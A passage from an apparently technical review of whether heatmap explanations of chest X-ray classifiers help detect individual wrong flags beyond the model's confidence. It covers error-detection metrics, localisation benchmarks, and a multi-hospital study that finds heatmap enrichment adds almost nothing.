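| 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 2 | 40% |

If a hospital sent the lowest-scoring flag to a second reader and accepted the other four, the error rate among accepted flags would fall from 40% to 25%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the risks in the last column, and lower is better. Here it is about 30%, compared with 13% for a perfect ranking of the same flags and 40% on average for a random one.

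Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Bernhardt and colleagues chose the AUROC because the AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if the score is no better at finding them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, preferred the AURC because it depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes. Some methods of estimating confidence change how the classifier is trained. If such a method added errors that are easy to detect, the AUROC could improve even though the classifier had become worse, whereas the extra errors would worsen the AURC.

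This disagreement matters less for heatmaps, because drawing a heatmap after the prediction does not change the prediction. The model makes the same errors with or without the heatmap score, so either measure gives a fair comparison. AURCs from different hospitals are still hard to compare, because the error rates differ regardless of how the predictions are ranked.

### Confidence as the competitor

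The standard baseline to compare a heatmap against is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Models that choose one answer from several usually end with a step called softmax, which turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest of these is called the maximum-probability baseline. It requires no extra computation because the model already calculates it.

For a single finding, the model gives "present" a probability of *p* and "absent" a probability of 1 − *p*. Using the larger probability as the model's confidence can rank cases wrongly when the threshold is not 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the model flags cases with scores of 0.3 and 0.5. Their larger probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, so the case nearer the threshold would count as more confident. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided this by using the probability of the answer the model gave,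 which here is 0.3 and 0.5. Among flags for one finding, this gives the same order as the margin between score and threshold.

Rounding can also make the baseline look worse than it is, and so make a heatmap score look better by comparison. Jaeger and colleagues found that the usual 32-bit number format rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erased their order. For a vision transformer on one set of photographs, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the baseline's error-detection AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

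Test-time augmentation is a second way to measure confidence. The software makes altered copies of the image, runs the model on each, and measures how much the scores differ. Chapagai and colleagues used a single copy, the X-ray's mirror image. They had also mirrored images during training, so mirroring should not change the model's score much. They measured disagreement as the absolute difference between the scores for the original and the mirror image, and used the average of the two scores as *p*.

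Suppose one X-ray scores 0.70 for pneumothorax and its mirror image scores 0.48, while another X-ray scores 0.60 and its mirror image 0.58. Both pairs average 0.59, so they have the same margin. But the disagreement is 0.22 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second, which is a reason to trust the first flag less.

### Testing whether the heatmap adds anything

To find out whether a heatmap score adds anything to the model's confidence score, researchers have to combine the two and check whether the combination detects errors better than confidence alone. Comparing their separate AUROCs is not enough. A heatmap score with an AUROC above 0.5 could still add nothing if it flags the same errors as confidence, and one that is weaker than confidence could still help if it flags errors that confidence misses.

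Logistic regression is a simple way to do this. It estimates the chance that a flag is correct from a weighted sum:

logit(chance correct) = *a* + *b*₁ × margin + *b*₂ × agreement between the copies + *b*₃ × heatmap score.

The researcher fits the formula once with the last term and once without it, then compares the error-detection AUROCs of the two versions. The comparison must use patients left out of the fitting, because an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,080 NIH patients and tested them on another 3,081, as well as on the patients from Stanford and Hanoi. They kept the weights fixed at the new sites to match the situation of a hospital that installs a finished product and has no labelled cases of its own. They estimated the uncertainty of each difference by resampling the test patients with replacement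 1,000 times.

### How good is confidence at finding errors?

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images in 2022. Three sets contained tiny images, 28 pixels on each side, of colon tissue, kidney cells and organs on CT. The others contained chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and photographs of the retina. The rivals to maximum probability included:

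- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with different random parts switched off.
- Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks.
- TrustScore, which checks whether the network's internal representation of an image lies closer to training images of the predicted class than to those of other classes.
- ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer.

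They trained each classifier five times. None of the other methods consistently beat maximum probability, even when they repeated most of the comparisons with two other types of network. Ensembles often classified more accurately, raising AUROC from 0.899 to 0.918 on the retinal photographs, but they were not consistently better at identifying the errors that remained. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse on the kidney cells and chest X-rays.

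Current scores, including maximum probability, reached error-detection AUROCs above 0.75 on every set, well above chance. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the cut-off so that 80% of correct predictions passed, a very high share of errors also passed on most sets.

Their test images mostly came from the same sources as the training images. Jaeger and colleagues added changes that can occur in use, such as blurred images and unfamiliar subtypes of a known class. They tested 12 scores with convolutional networks and nine with vision transformers, mostly on everyday photographs but also on CAMELYON, a set of tissue images. No published alternative beat the maximum-probability baselines across the range of changes.

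Testing on a single dataset is not enough, because a method that does well on one can do badly on another. With a convolutional network on the CAMELYON tissue images, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.5%, compared with 1.0% for maximum probability (lower is better). It kept a small lead on tissue images that differed from the training data, at 13.2% against 14.3%, but did far worse on wildlife photographs, at 14.3% against 6.2%.

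Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, ran a similar benchmark on four biomedical tasks. For chest X-rays, they combined images from the NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC collections and trained a DenseNet-121. To imitate a new hospital, they left either the NIH or the CheXpert images out of training and tested on those. The table gives the AURC in percent for four of their nine scores, each averaged over three training runs. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra output that indicates uncertainty about an answer.

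| Confidence score | Familiar source | Artificially degraded images | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Maximum probability with Monte Carlo dropout | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepGamblers | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

ConfidNet does better than plain maximum probability in all three columns, but by at most 0.3 percentage points. On microscope images of cells, it did much worse, at 21.9% against 13.3% for familiar images and 61.9% against 32.4% for new batches. Monte Carlo dropout was the most useful addition overall, though it averages the maximum probability over several runs rather than replacing it. On chest X-rays, the choice of score matters less than the change of source, which raised the AURC of maximum probability by 7.8 points. The AURC does not show how much of this increase came from additional mistakes and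 how much from poorer ranking.

The same score could also do well at one new hospital and badly at another. On photographs of skin lesions, one learned confidence score beat all others when Bungert and colleagues held out images from a New York cancer centre, but did poorly when they held out images from a hospital in Barcelona. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, a workshop paper on diabetic eye disease, reports that even state-of-the-art models failed when they had to withhold uncertain predictions on images unlike their training data. It is therefore risky to choose any error detector, whether or not it uses heatmaps, on evidence from one hospital.

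Confidence performs similarly in more recent work on chest X-rays. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, tested 13 methods on MIMIC images with a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer. They calculated the error-detection AUROC for each finding and averaged the results, which avoids the pooling problem. Most methods scored between 0.70 and 0.75, with ensembles among the best. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Baur and colleagues calculated up to three scores per method and reported only the highest. They also did not list plain maximum probability among the 13 methods, so their results cannot be used to tell how much the more elaborate methods improve on it.

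Steinmetz and colleagues have since prepared a wider comparison of ten scores on eight collections of small medical images and three external test sets (2026 preprint; code released as *FailCatcher* by pstnmz). One of the scores is test-time augmentation. Another is built partly from an explanation, since it uses SHAP to weight the network's internal features.

Bernhardt and colleagues and Baur and colleagues ranked positive and negative predictions together, so the model's answer may have raised their scores. In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues measured only 0.61 to 0.69 for confidence among positive predictions alone. At 0.65, confidence puts about one pair in three in the wrong order, so a heatmap score could do much better.

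## Do heatmaps mark the disease when the model is right and something else when it is wrong?

Heatmaps can catch errors that the model's confidence misses only if the heatmaps of wrong flags differ from those of correct ones. Most people expect them to differ in location, with the bright area on the abnormality when the model is right and somewhere else when it is wrong. Researchers have tested the first half of this expectation many times but the second half much less, partly because a wrong flag has no abnormality to outline.

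### How well heatmaps find a disease that is present

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on ten findings in the CheXpert test set. Harvard Medical School reported on the results, which were unfavourable to the heatmaps. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave a human benchmark for the heatmaps. All five knew which findings were present and only had to locate them.

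Saporta and colleagues used two measures. The hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. The overlap compares whole areas, after a program has turned the heatmap into an outline by keeping only its brighter pixels:

overlap = (area inside both outlines) / (area inside at least one of them).

Suppose a nodule covers 100 pixels and the bright part of the heatmap covers 300, including the whole nodule. The brightest pixel may well fall inside the nodule and count as a hit, but the overlap is only 100/300, or 0.33.

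Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' and its overlap 24.0% lower. Its hit rate was significantly lower for seven of the ten findings and significantly higher for none. Its overlap was worse for five findings but better for atelectasis and consolidation. Overlap also penalizes radiologists, because they draw the edges of a hazy patch differently from one another. Their highest average overlap was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

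The largest gap was for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 65.9% below the radiologists'. Heatmaps did worse on small findings and on long or irregular ones. Saporta and colleagues reviewed the images with a radiologist and saw that a heatmap often covered several separate abnormalities with one large patch that extended onto normal tissue. They suspect this is partly because the heatmap is made from a coarse grid. These results came from averaging the heatmaps of several networks. A single network had lower overlap for all ten findings, so a product that runs only one may do worse.

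The model could classify a finding well and still localise it poorly. For support devices, such as pacemakers and chest tubes, its AUROC was 0.969, but the brightest pixel fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. A radiologist who rejected every flag where the brightest pixel missed the device would reject most of the correct ones.

When a prediction is correct but the heatmap is misplaced, the model may have used a shortcut, which the heatmap shows accurately. Alternatively, the model may have used the right region and the heatmap method misrepresented it, or both may be at fault. Saporta and colleagues argue that these cases are hard to distinguish using a localisation score. They call a sound model with an inaccurate heatmap their "nightmare scenario", because a hospital could discard the model over the heatmap's error.

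None of this shows what heatmaps look like when the model is wrong. Both measures need a reference outline, and radiologists draw one only if the finding is present. In their main comparison, Saporta and colleagues left out X-rays without the finding so as not to penalise the heatmaps for the classifier's mistakes. This is a sensible way to measure localisation, but it removes every X-ray the model wrongly flagged. A 60% hit rate on X-rays with the disease doesn't help readers spot errors if the heatmaps for wrongly flagged X-rays peak in equally convincing places.

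### Does confidence go with a well-placed heatmap?

In one analysis that included wrong predictions, Saporta and colleagues compared the model's probability with the overlap. Across 2,365 pairs of an X-ray and a finding, the rank correlation was 0.285. It was positive for every finding and reached 0.690 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They therefore suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use when the model makes a positive prediction with high confidence.

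The way they scored errors probably produces part of this correlation. When the model flags a finding that isn't there, the X-ray has no reference outline for it, so the overlap is zero wherever the heatmap lies. For missed findings, the program erased the heatmap's outline if the model's probability fell below a cut-off, so the overlap is again zero. X-rays with neither outline have no defined overlap, which is presumably why only 2,365 of the 6,680 possible pairs remained.

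Four invented cases show the effect:

| Case | Model's probability | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Correct flag | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Wrong flag | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missed finding | 0.2 | 0 |

The rank correlation between probability and overlap is 0.89, but only because the errors have lower probabilities and automatically get an overlap of zero. The two correct flags have equally good heatmaps, so confidence does not indicate how well a heatmap locates a disease that the model has recognised.

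Such zeros were probably common in the real data. The analysis included 50 pairs for lung lesions, but Chapagai and colleagues counted only 10 X-rays with a lesion among the 720 frontal images in CheXpert's validation and test sets, so most of the 50 were probably wrong flags. To that extent, the correlation reflects the known fact that confident flags are more often correct.

Saporta and colleagues also compared confidence with hits using only X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the finding. Confidence was positively correlated with hits for four of the ten findings. This analysis can still include findings the model missed, because a heatmap has a brightest pixel whether or not the model flags the finding. So for some findings a confident prediction seems to come with a better-placed heatmap, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the pooled figure, and it excludes wrong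 flags.

A more recent benchmark, *XBench* (2025), tested models that learn to match X-rays with text. It reports a strong correlation between how well a model recognises findings and how well it locates them. Localisation was much poorer for small or diffuse abnormalities, as Saporta and colleagues also found. Because the correlation is between whole models, it may help a hospital choose a product, but a radiologist can't use it to decide which of two flags from the same model to doubt.

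### Heatmaps that resemble an average patient

A heatmap can mark the disease without depending much on the patient's X-ray. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, and fluid around the lungs usually collects at the bottom. Averaging radiologists' outlines of a finding across many patients shows where it tends to be. Arun and colleagues found in 2020 that such an average matched pneumothorax outlines as well as or better than seven of the eight heatmap methods they tested. They recommended using networks trained to detect or outline abnormalities when users need the location.

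*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found a similar problem when it compared heatmaps with where radiologists looked on 91 chest X-rays. People tend to look near the centre of an image, so a heatmap concentrated there gets some credit whatever it shows. The study concluded that a meaningful score has to correct for this.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad applied the template test to newer systems in 2026. They audited four vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. As such a model produces its answer, it gives parts of the image different weights, called attention, which software can draw as a heatmap. The team compared these heatmaps with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and another set of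 patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2 agreed best with the markings, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models.

On typical cases, however, the heatmaps were no more accurate than average anatomical templates, according to a Russian news article on the audit, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"). MAIRA-2 and MedGemma demonstrably located a finding on the particular image only when it was in an unusual place, which is some evidence that their heatmaps use the image.

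A template cannot detect errors because it is the same for every flag of a given finding, correct or wrong. Any score based on it gives all those flags the same value, so its error-detection AUROC within that finding is 0.5. Heatmaps that closely follow the template would do little better, even if their hit rate were excellent.

The Hyderabad team also found that localisation got worse when they removed diagnostic information from the models' input. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, a model that wrongly diagnosed fluid around the lung would tend to highlight the base of the lung, where a radiologist would look for it, and the heatmap would look plausible despite the mistake. This is still a hypothesis, because the drop in performance does not by itself show what happens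 when the diagnosis is wrong.

Other work suggests that some models are better at giving a finding's usual location than its actual one. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose and medical language models on locating findings directly, without heatmaps. GPT-4, by then an old model, did well on findings with a fixed anatomical position but struggled with those that can occur in many places.

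The evidence on MedGemma is mixed. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measured how much of the model's attention fell inside radiologists' boxes on 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The share was 0.037 for the true box, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box and 0.052 for a random box far away. On the CheXpert outlines, no heatmap method for vision-language models placed more than 22% of the heatmap inside the abnormality. But in the same study, heatmaps from two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays matched the correct outlines better than shuffled ones on every measure. Poor results for vision-language models therefore don't apply to the classifiers used in most research on error detection.

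Vision-language models can also be right without using the image. In one test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8% of 80 questions correctly, compared with 81.3% for a radiologist. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 76%. When a model answers this way, its heatmap may mark almost anything, even when the answer is correct.

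### Who decides whether a heatmap is plausible?

Overlap with an outline is a stand-in for a clinician's judgement, and the two can differ. The Hyderabad team showed 124 cases to two radiologists, who rated MedGemma's heatmaps above MAIRA-2's even though MAIRA-2's had better overlap. The researchers think the two may have preferred broader heatmaps to tight ones because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent.

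Overlap and radiologists' ratings do not always disagree. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from an image-generating model on a five-point scale, without seeing the reference boxes. Their ratings correlated moderately with overlap, with rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.43. At that level, one set of heatmaps could easily score higher on overlap and another on ratings, so two studies that each report a different measure could reach opposite conclusions.

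### Wrong flags on real abnormalities

Zain and colleagues examined errors directly, using the same three models as in their randomisation test. They generated 1,528 Integrated Gradients heatmaps for images from the VinDr-CXR training set. A box counted if two of three readers agreed on it.

In one group of errors, called wrong-class flags, the X-ray shows an abnormality but the model mislabels it. The heatmaps still tended to fall on the real abnormality, as in the earlier example of the collapsed lung that a model labels as pneumonia.

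We can only say that a heatmap "tends to fall on" a region if we know how much of it would fall there by chance. This expected amount is called the null. Zain and colleagues used an analytic null, meaning they calculated it instead of simulating it. The simplest analytic null assumes the heatmap is spread evenly over the image, so a box covering 10% of the X-ray would contain 10% of the heatmap's total.

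When Zain and colleagues pooled the models, wrong-class flags exceeded the null by 9.8%. A null share of 10% would rise to 19.8% if this is a difference in percentage points, or to about 11% if it is a relative difference. The excess is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶), but the *p* value does not measure how large the effect is.

An evenly spread heatmap is also a weak baseline. If the chest fills half of the image and contains every box, a heatmap spread evenly over the chest would put twice as much of its total in each box as one spread evenly over the whole image, without any information about the patient's disease. A comparison with boxes from other patients with the same finding would be stricter, because a heatmap could then score well only by responding to the individual X-ray.

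For error detection, the more important comparison is between wrong flags and correct ones. Even if wrong flags exceed the null, the heatmap would still be a useful warning if correct flags exceed it by much more. Zain and colleagues describe the overlap on correct predictions as modest, with at most 15.3% of the heatmap inside the boxes. This makes a large gap seem unlikely, but it doesn't measure how well the overlap separates wrong flags from correct ones.

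Zain and colleagues also called a missed finding "attentive" if the heatmap marked the missed abnormality and "blind" if it did not. For Swin-B, the vision transformer, 51.4% of misses were attentive. The heatmaps were generated for whichever finding the model scored highest, so an attentive miss may only mean that the evidence for that finding was in the same place as the missed abnormality, not that the model detected the abnormality and misclassified it. Every missed case of an enlarged heart was attentive, but the heart is so large and central that many heatmaps would cover part of it.

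A single dataset can show that a heatmap can mark real disease while the model's answer is wrong, but it cannot show how often this happens at other hospitals or whether the relation between heatmaps and errors varies between hospitals, as Chapagai and colleagues point out. The rule of explaining only the top-scoring finding also excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, which are among the most important findings in practice. Zain and colleagues present their audit as a warning for people who validate a model before use.

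### What example heatmaps can show

Many papers on medical image classifiers don't compare heatmaps from correct and incorrect predictions. They show a few heatmaps, or report clinicians' ratings only for heatmaps from correct predictions.

*PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine broad categories, such as "obstructive lung diseases" and "chest wall changes". Clinicians reviewed 100 of its Grad-CAM heatmaps, all from correct classifications. They found a complete or partial match with the expected region in 95% of them and gave an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, although 9% of the heatmaps visibly responded to artefacts. The network misclassified 145 of its 1,347 test images, and the clinicians could have rated heatmaps from those errors in the same way.

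Without those ratings, the figure of 95% says little about errors. Suppose that half of a model's flags are wrong and that 95% of the correct ones have a matching heatmap. What a match means then depends entirely on the wrong flags:

| Wrong flags with a matching heatmap | Chance that a flag is correct if its heatmap matches | Chance that a flag is correct if its heatmap does not match |
|---|---|---|
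| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |

In the first row, the heatmap doesn't help tell correct flags from wrong ones. In the second, a mismatch is a serious warning of an error but occurs for only about one flag in eight, and a match provides little reassurance. In the third, the heatmap would be good at detecting errors. The ratings of Wu and colleagues are compatible with all three rows.

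Ratings for other models can be much lower. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention heatmaps from a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, and considered the location clinically acceptable in 54.3% of cases. In another 26.7%, the heatmap missed the disease entirely, mostly because it fell on pacemaker leads and other hardware. Higher-contrast colours did not fix this in a follow-up with 12 cases. The gap between 54.3% and 95% may come from the models, the images, the grading scale or the choice of cases, so neither figure is a general estimate of how plausible heatmaps are.

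Some studies have too few errors to examine. *TrustNet* (Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues, 2026) combined Grad-CAM with a measure of uncertainty to detect strokes on CT scans, and reported a specificity and precision of 100%. A specificity of 100% means that the test behind that figure produced no false positives, so it can't show how heatmaps differ between false positives and true positives. Any examples of false positives would have to come from other images, and a handful of them would be only anecdotal evidence.

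A handful of examples can mislead partly because of chance. If heatmaps had no relation to correctness, and a figure showed three correct and three wrong predictions chosen at random, all three correct ones would still have better-looking heatmaps than the wrong ones in an average of one in 20 such figures. Authors rarely choose at random, though. Someone with 1,202 correct and 145 wrong predictions to pick from, as Wu and colleagues had, could almost certainly find six that illustrate any pattern, including the reverse one. They could do this without being dishonest, because most people look for clear examples when they make a figure.

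Chapagai and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their examples with a stated rule. For each model, they showed the correct flag and the wrong flag whose heatmap scores were closest to the median of their group. These examples are therefore typical, at least by that one score. The pictures are still only illustrations, and the evidence comes from the thousands of flags used to calculate the medians.

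### What a fair comparison needs

The researcher first needs a set of correct and wrong flags, either all of them or a random sample. Both groups need to be large. With 50 flags in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two percentages is up to about 20 points, and with 500 in each it is still about 6. The groups should also contain the same findings in similar proportions, because pooling different findings can make a useless score look informative.

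Overlap with an outline of the disease can't be used to compare correct and wrong flags, because a wrong flag has no disease to outline. Clinicians can rate the heatmaps for both, but only if they don't know which flags are correct. Even then, a radiologist who sees no pneumonia on the X-ray will probably give any pneumonia heatmap a low rating. The ratings would then separate correct from wrong flags very well, but they would reflect the radiologist's own diagnosis and not the heatmap. To measure what the heatmap contributes, the study would also have to record how well the same radiologists judge the flags without it.

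A program that scores heatmaps without seeing the diagnosis avoids this difficulty and can process thousands of flags, but it measures plausibility more crudely. Its scores should beat those of an average template for the same finding, and they must also provide information that the model's confidence doesn't.

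## Do heatmaps detect errors beyond the model's confidence, at the training hospital and at new ones?

In a November 2026 preprint, Chapagai and colleagues collected more than 21,000 flags from each of their two models, scored the heatmaps without using the diagnosis, and checked whether the scores identified the wrong flags. As far as they know, nobody had tested whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does when a model moves to a different hospital.

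Before the analysis, they expected heatmaps for the same finding to concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital, and wrong flags to have less concentrated heatmaps than correct ones. They also expected a detector that combined this concentration with the model's confidence to find more errors at new hospitals than one that used confidence alone.

### Two models at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on 76,491 NIH X-rays, chose the thresholds on 13,795 others, and tested on 21,834 X-rays from NIH patients who appeared in neither set. They also tested the unchanged models on 720 frontal CheXpert X-rays from Stanford and the 3,000 VinDr-CXR test X-rays from Hanoi. They matched 12 findings across the datasets, although the Stanford X-rays have labels for only eight of them. Each model made one decision for each labeled finding on each X-ray, or 303,768 in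 total.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per model | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| DenseNet-121 flags (share wrong) | 19,862 (64.2%) | 480 (47.1%) | 1,160 (56.6%) |
| ViT-B/16 flags (share wrong) | 20,214 (65.7%) | 679 (48.6%) | 1,502 (63.0%) |

Both models still ranked X-rays fairly well at the new hospitals. For the findings that NIH and Stanford share, DenseNet-121's average classification AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. For the findings that NIH and Hanoi share, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Hanoi labels are cleaner.

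The thresholds transferred much worse. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) at NIH but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford, and the transformer detected none. For other findings, sensitivity rose. The transformer detected 49.5% of atelectasis cases at NIH and 70.0% at Stanford. A hospital that installed either model would therefore face a different mix of errors than in the NIH validation, so a warning about individual cases would be especially useful there.

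### Where the heatmaps peaked

Chapagai and colleagues first compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 findings at Stanford. DenseNet-121's heatmap peaked inside the reference outline for 57.5% of them (95% confidence interval 52.9% to 61.9%), and the transformer's for 38.1%. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time (86.2% to 91.5%). DenseNet-121's hit rate varied widely between findings. It was 96.4% for an enlarged heart at NIH and 5.3% for pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) in Hanoi.

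When the model flags an outlined finding, the flag is correct, so the same data show how often correct flags have a misplaced peak. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's heatmap peak fell inside the outline for 68.7% of the findings it flagged, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings. The model seems to locate a disease better when it detects it. But a radiologist who rejected every flag with a peak outside the abnormality would reject nearly a third of the correct ones.

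The transformer's hit rate was lower among flagged findings (15.1% vs. 36.8%). Grad-CAM explains this model poorly, as its disagreement with LIME and SHAP had already suggested.

### Enrichment in a small example

For error detection, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, the heatmap's share on the chest relative to the chest's share of the image.

The four-cell heatmaps of X-rays A and B from earlier, which had the same score, show what this adds. Suppose the chest fills the left column, which is half of the image:

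| | X-ray A | X-ray B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Share of heatmap on the chest | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Enrichment | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |

If A's evidence moved to the top right cell, A's enrichment would fall to 0. The highest possible enrichment is 1 divided by the chest's share of the image, so the maximum here is 2.

On real X-rays, a program marks the chest region by drawing one continuous outline around the lungs and heart. It extends the outline down to include the lowest corners of the lungs, where fluid collects, and widens it slightly on all sides. On average, 99.0% of the area that radiologists outlined at Stanford lies inside this region, so a heatmap on almost any real abnormality will have high enrichment.

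DenseNet-121's results suggest that most heatmaps will have an enrichment above 1, the value for an evenly spread heatmap, whether the model's flag is correct or wrong. Its median Grad-CAM enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of its flags fell below 1. The transformer's medians were lower, between 0.98 and 1.21.

### Heatmaps changed between hospitals, but in no consistent direction

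When Chapagai and colleagues pooled all findings, DenseNet-121's median enrichment hardly changed. It was 0.010 lower at Stanford than at NIH (interval −0.042 to 0.028) and 0.011 lower in Hanoi (−0.049 to 0.032). When each finding was compared separately, the heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags, with falls of 0.230 for an enlarged heart and 0.193 for pneumothorax. In Hanoi, they were less concentrated for four of ten findings. They did not become more concentrated for any finding at either hospital, so DenseNet-121 behaved as expected within individual findings.

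In Hanoi, the transformer's heatmaps became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two. At Stanford, its pooled enrichment rose by 0.203 (0.172 to 0.234), but this figure is misleading because Stanford has no label for infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadowing in the lung. Infiltration made up about a quarter of the transformer's NIH flags and had a median enrichment of only 0.576, so leaving it out of the comparison raised the median. Among the six findings that could be compared directly, enrichment rose substantially only for lung lesions.

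A hospital could use such changes in heatmaps to notice that its X-rays differ from the training data, but not to determine whether the model has become less reliable. DenseNet-121's heatmaps became less concentrated for several findings both at Stanford, where the model ranked X-rays worse than at NIH, and in Hanoi, where it ranked them better.

### Enrichment rarely separates correct flags from wrong ones

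The table gives each flag's AUROC for detecting errors, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and the threshold. The NIH figures come from the half of the test patients that Chapagai and colleagues did not use for fitting.

| Model and site | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 (0.468 to 0.502) | 0.646 (0.632 to 0.662) |
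| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 (0.586 to 0.649) | 0.685 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 (0.509 to 0.539) | 0.660 (0.647 to 0.673) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Confidence did better than enrichment in every row. Enrichment was clearly informative only for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The transformer's 0.524 at NIH is statistically above chance because the sample is large, but too low to be useful.

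When Chapagai and colleagues repeated the analysis with LIME and SHAP on smaller samples, the transformer's AUROCs stayed close to chance, between 0.470 and 0.544. Grad-CAM's poor fit for the transformer therefore probably doesn't alone explain the low AUROCs.

Results for individual findings were weaker still. For DenseNet-121, enrichment was reliably above chance in 3 of the 20 combinations of finding and site that had enough flags, while confidence was above chance in 14. For the transformer, enrichment was above chance in none of 23 combinations and below chance in six, while confidence was above chance in 18. If enrichment were unrelated to whether a flag was correct, about one 95% interval in 40 would fall entirely below 0.5 by luck, so six out of 23 is more than luck would readily explain. For some findings, the transformer's heatmaps were apparently more concentrated on the chest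 when its flags were wrong than when they were correct, so trusting them would be slightly worse than ignoring them.

Suppose a hospital in Hanoi accepted only half of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags and sent the rest to a second reader. Overall, 56.6% of the flags were wrong. Accepting the half with the highest enrichment would lower the error rate among accepted flags to 50.3%, and accepting the half with the largest confidence margin would lower it to 42.1%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the error rate from 63.6% to 64.8%. Selecting by confidence helped at every site, but in Hanoi the less confident half still contained about 168 of the 504 correct flags, so the hospital could not discard that half without review.

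### Adding enrichment to confidence

Among flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence, so it could still have caught errors that confidence missed. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with the logistic formula described earlier, using the weights from NIH at all three sites. Both versions of the formula include the margin and the mirror-image agreement.

| Model and site | Without enrichment | With enrichment | Change (95% interval) |
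|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

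The largest gain was 0.0048, and no interval extends above 0.0104, which is the basis for the claim that enrichment never added more than 0.011. A gain of 0.011 would put only about 11 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order, so the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useful gain for this detector.

The only change that clearly differs from zero was in Hanoi, where adding enrichment made DenseNet-121's error detector worse, although enrichment alone was informative there.

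### Did the meaning of a plausible heatmap reverse?

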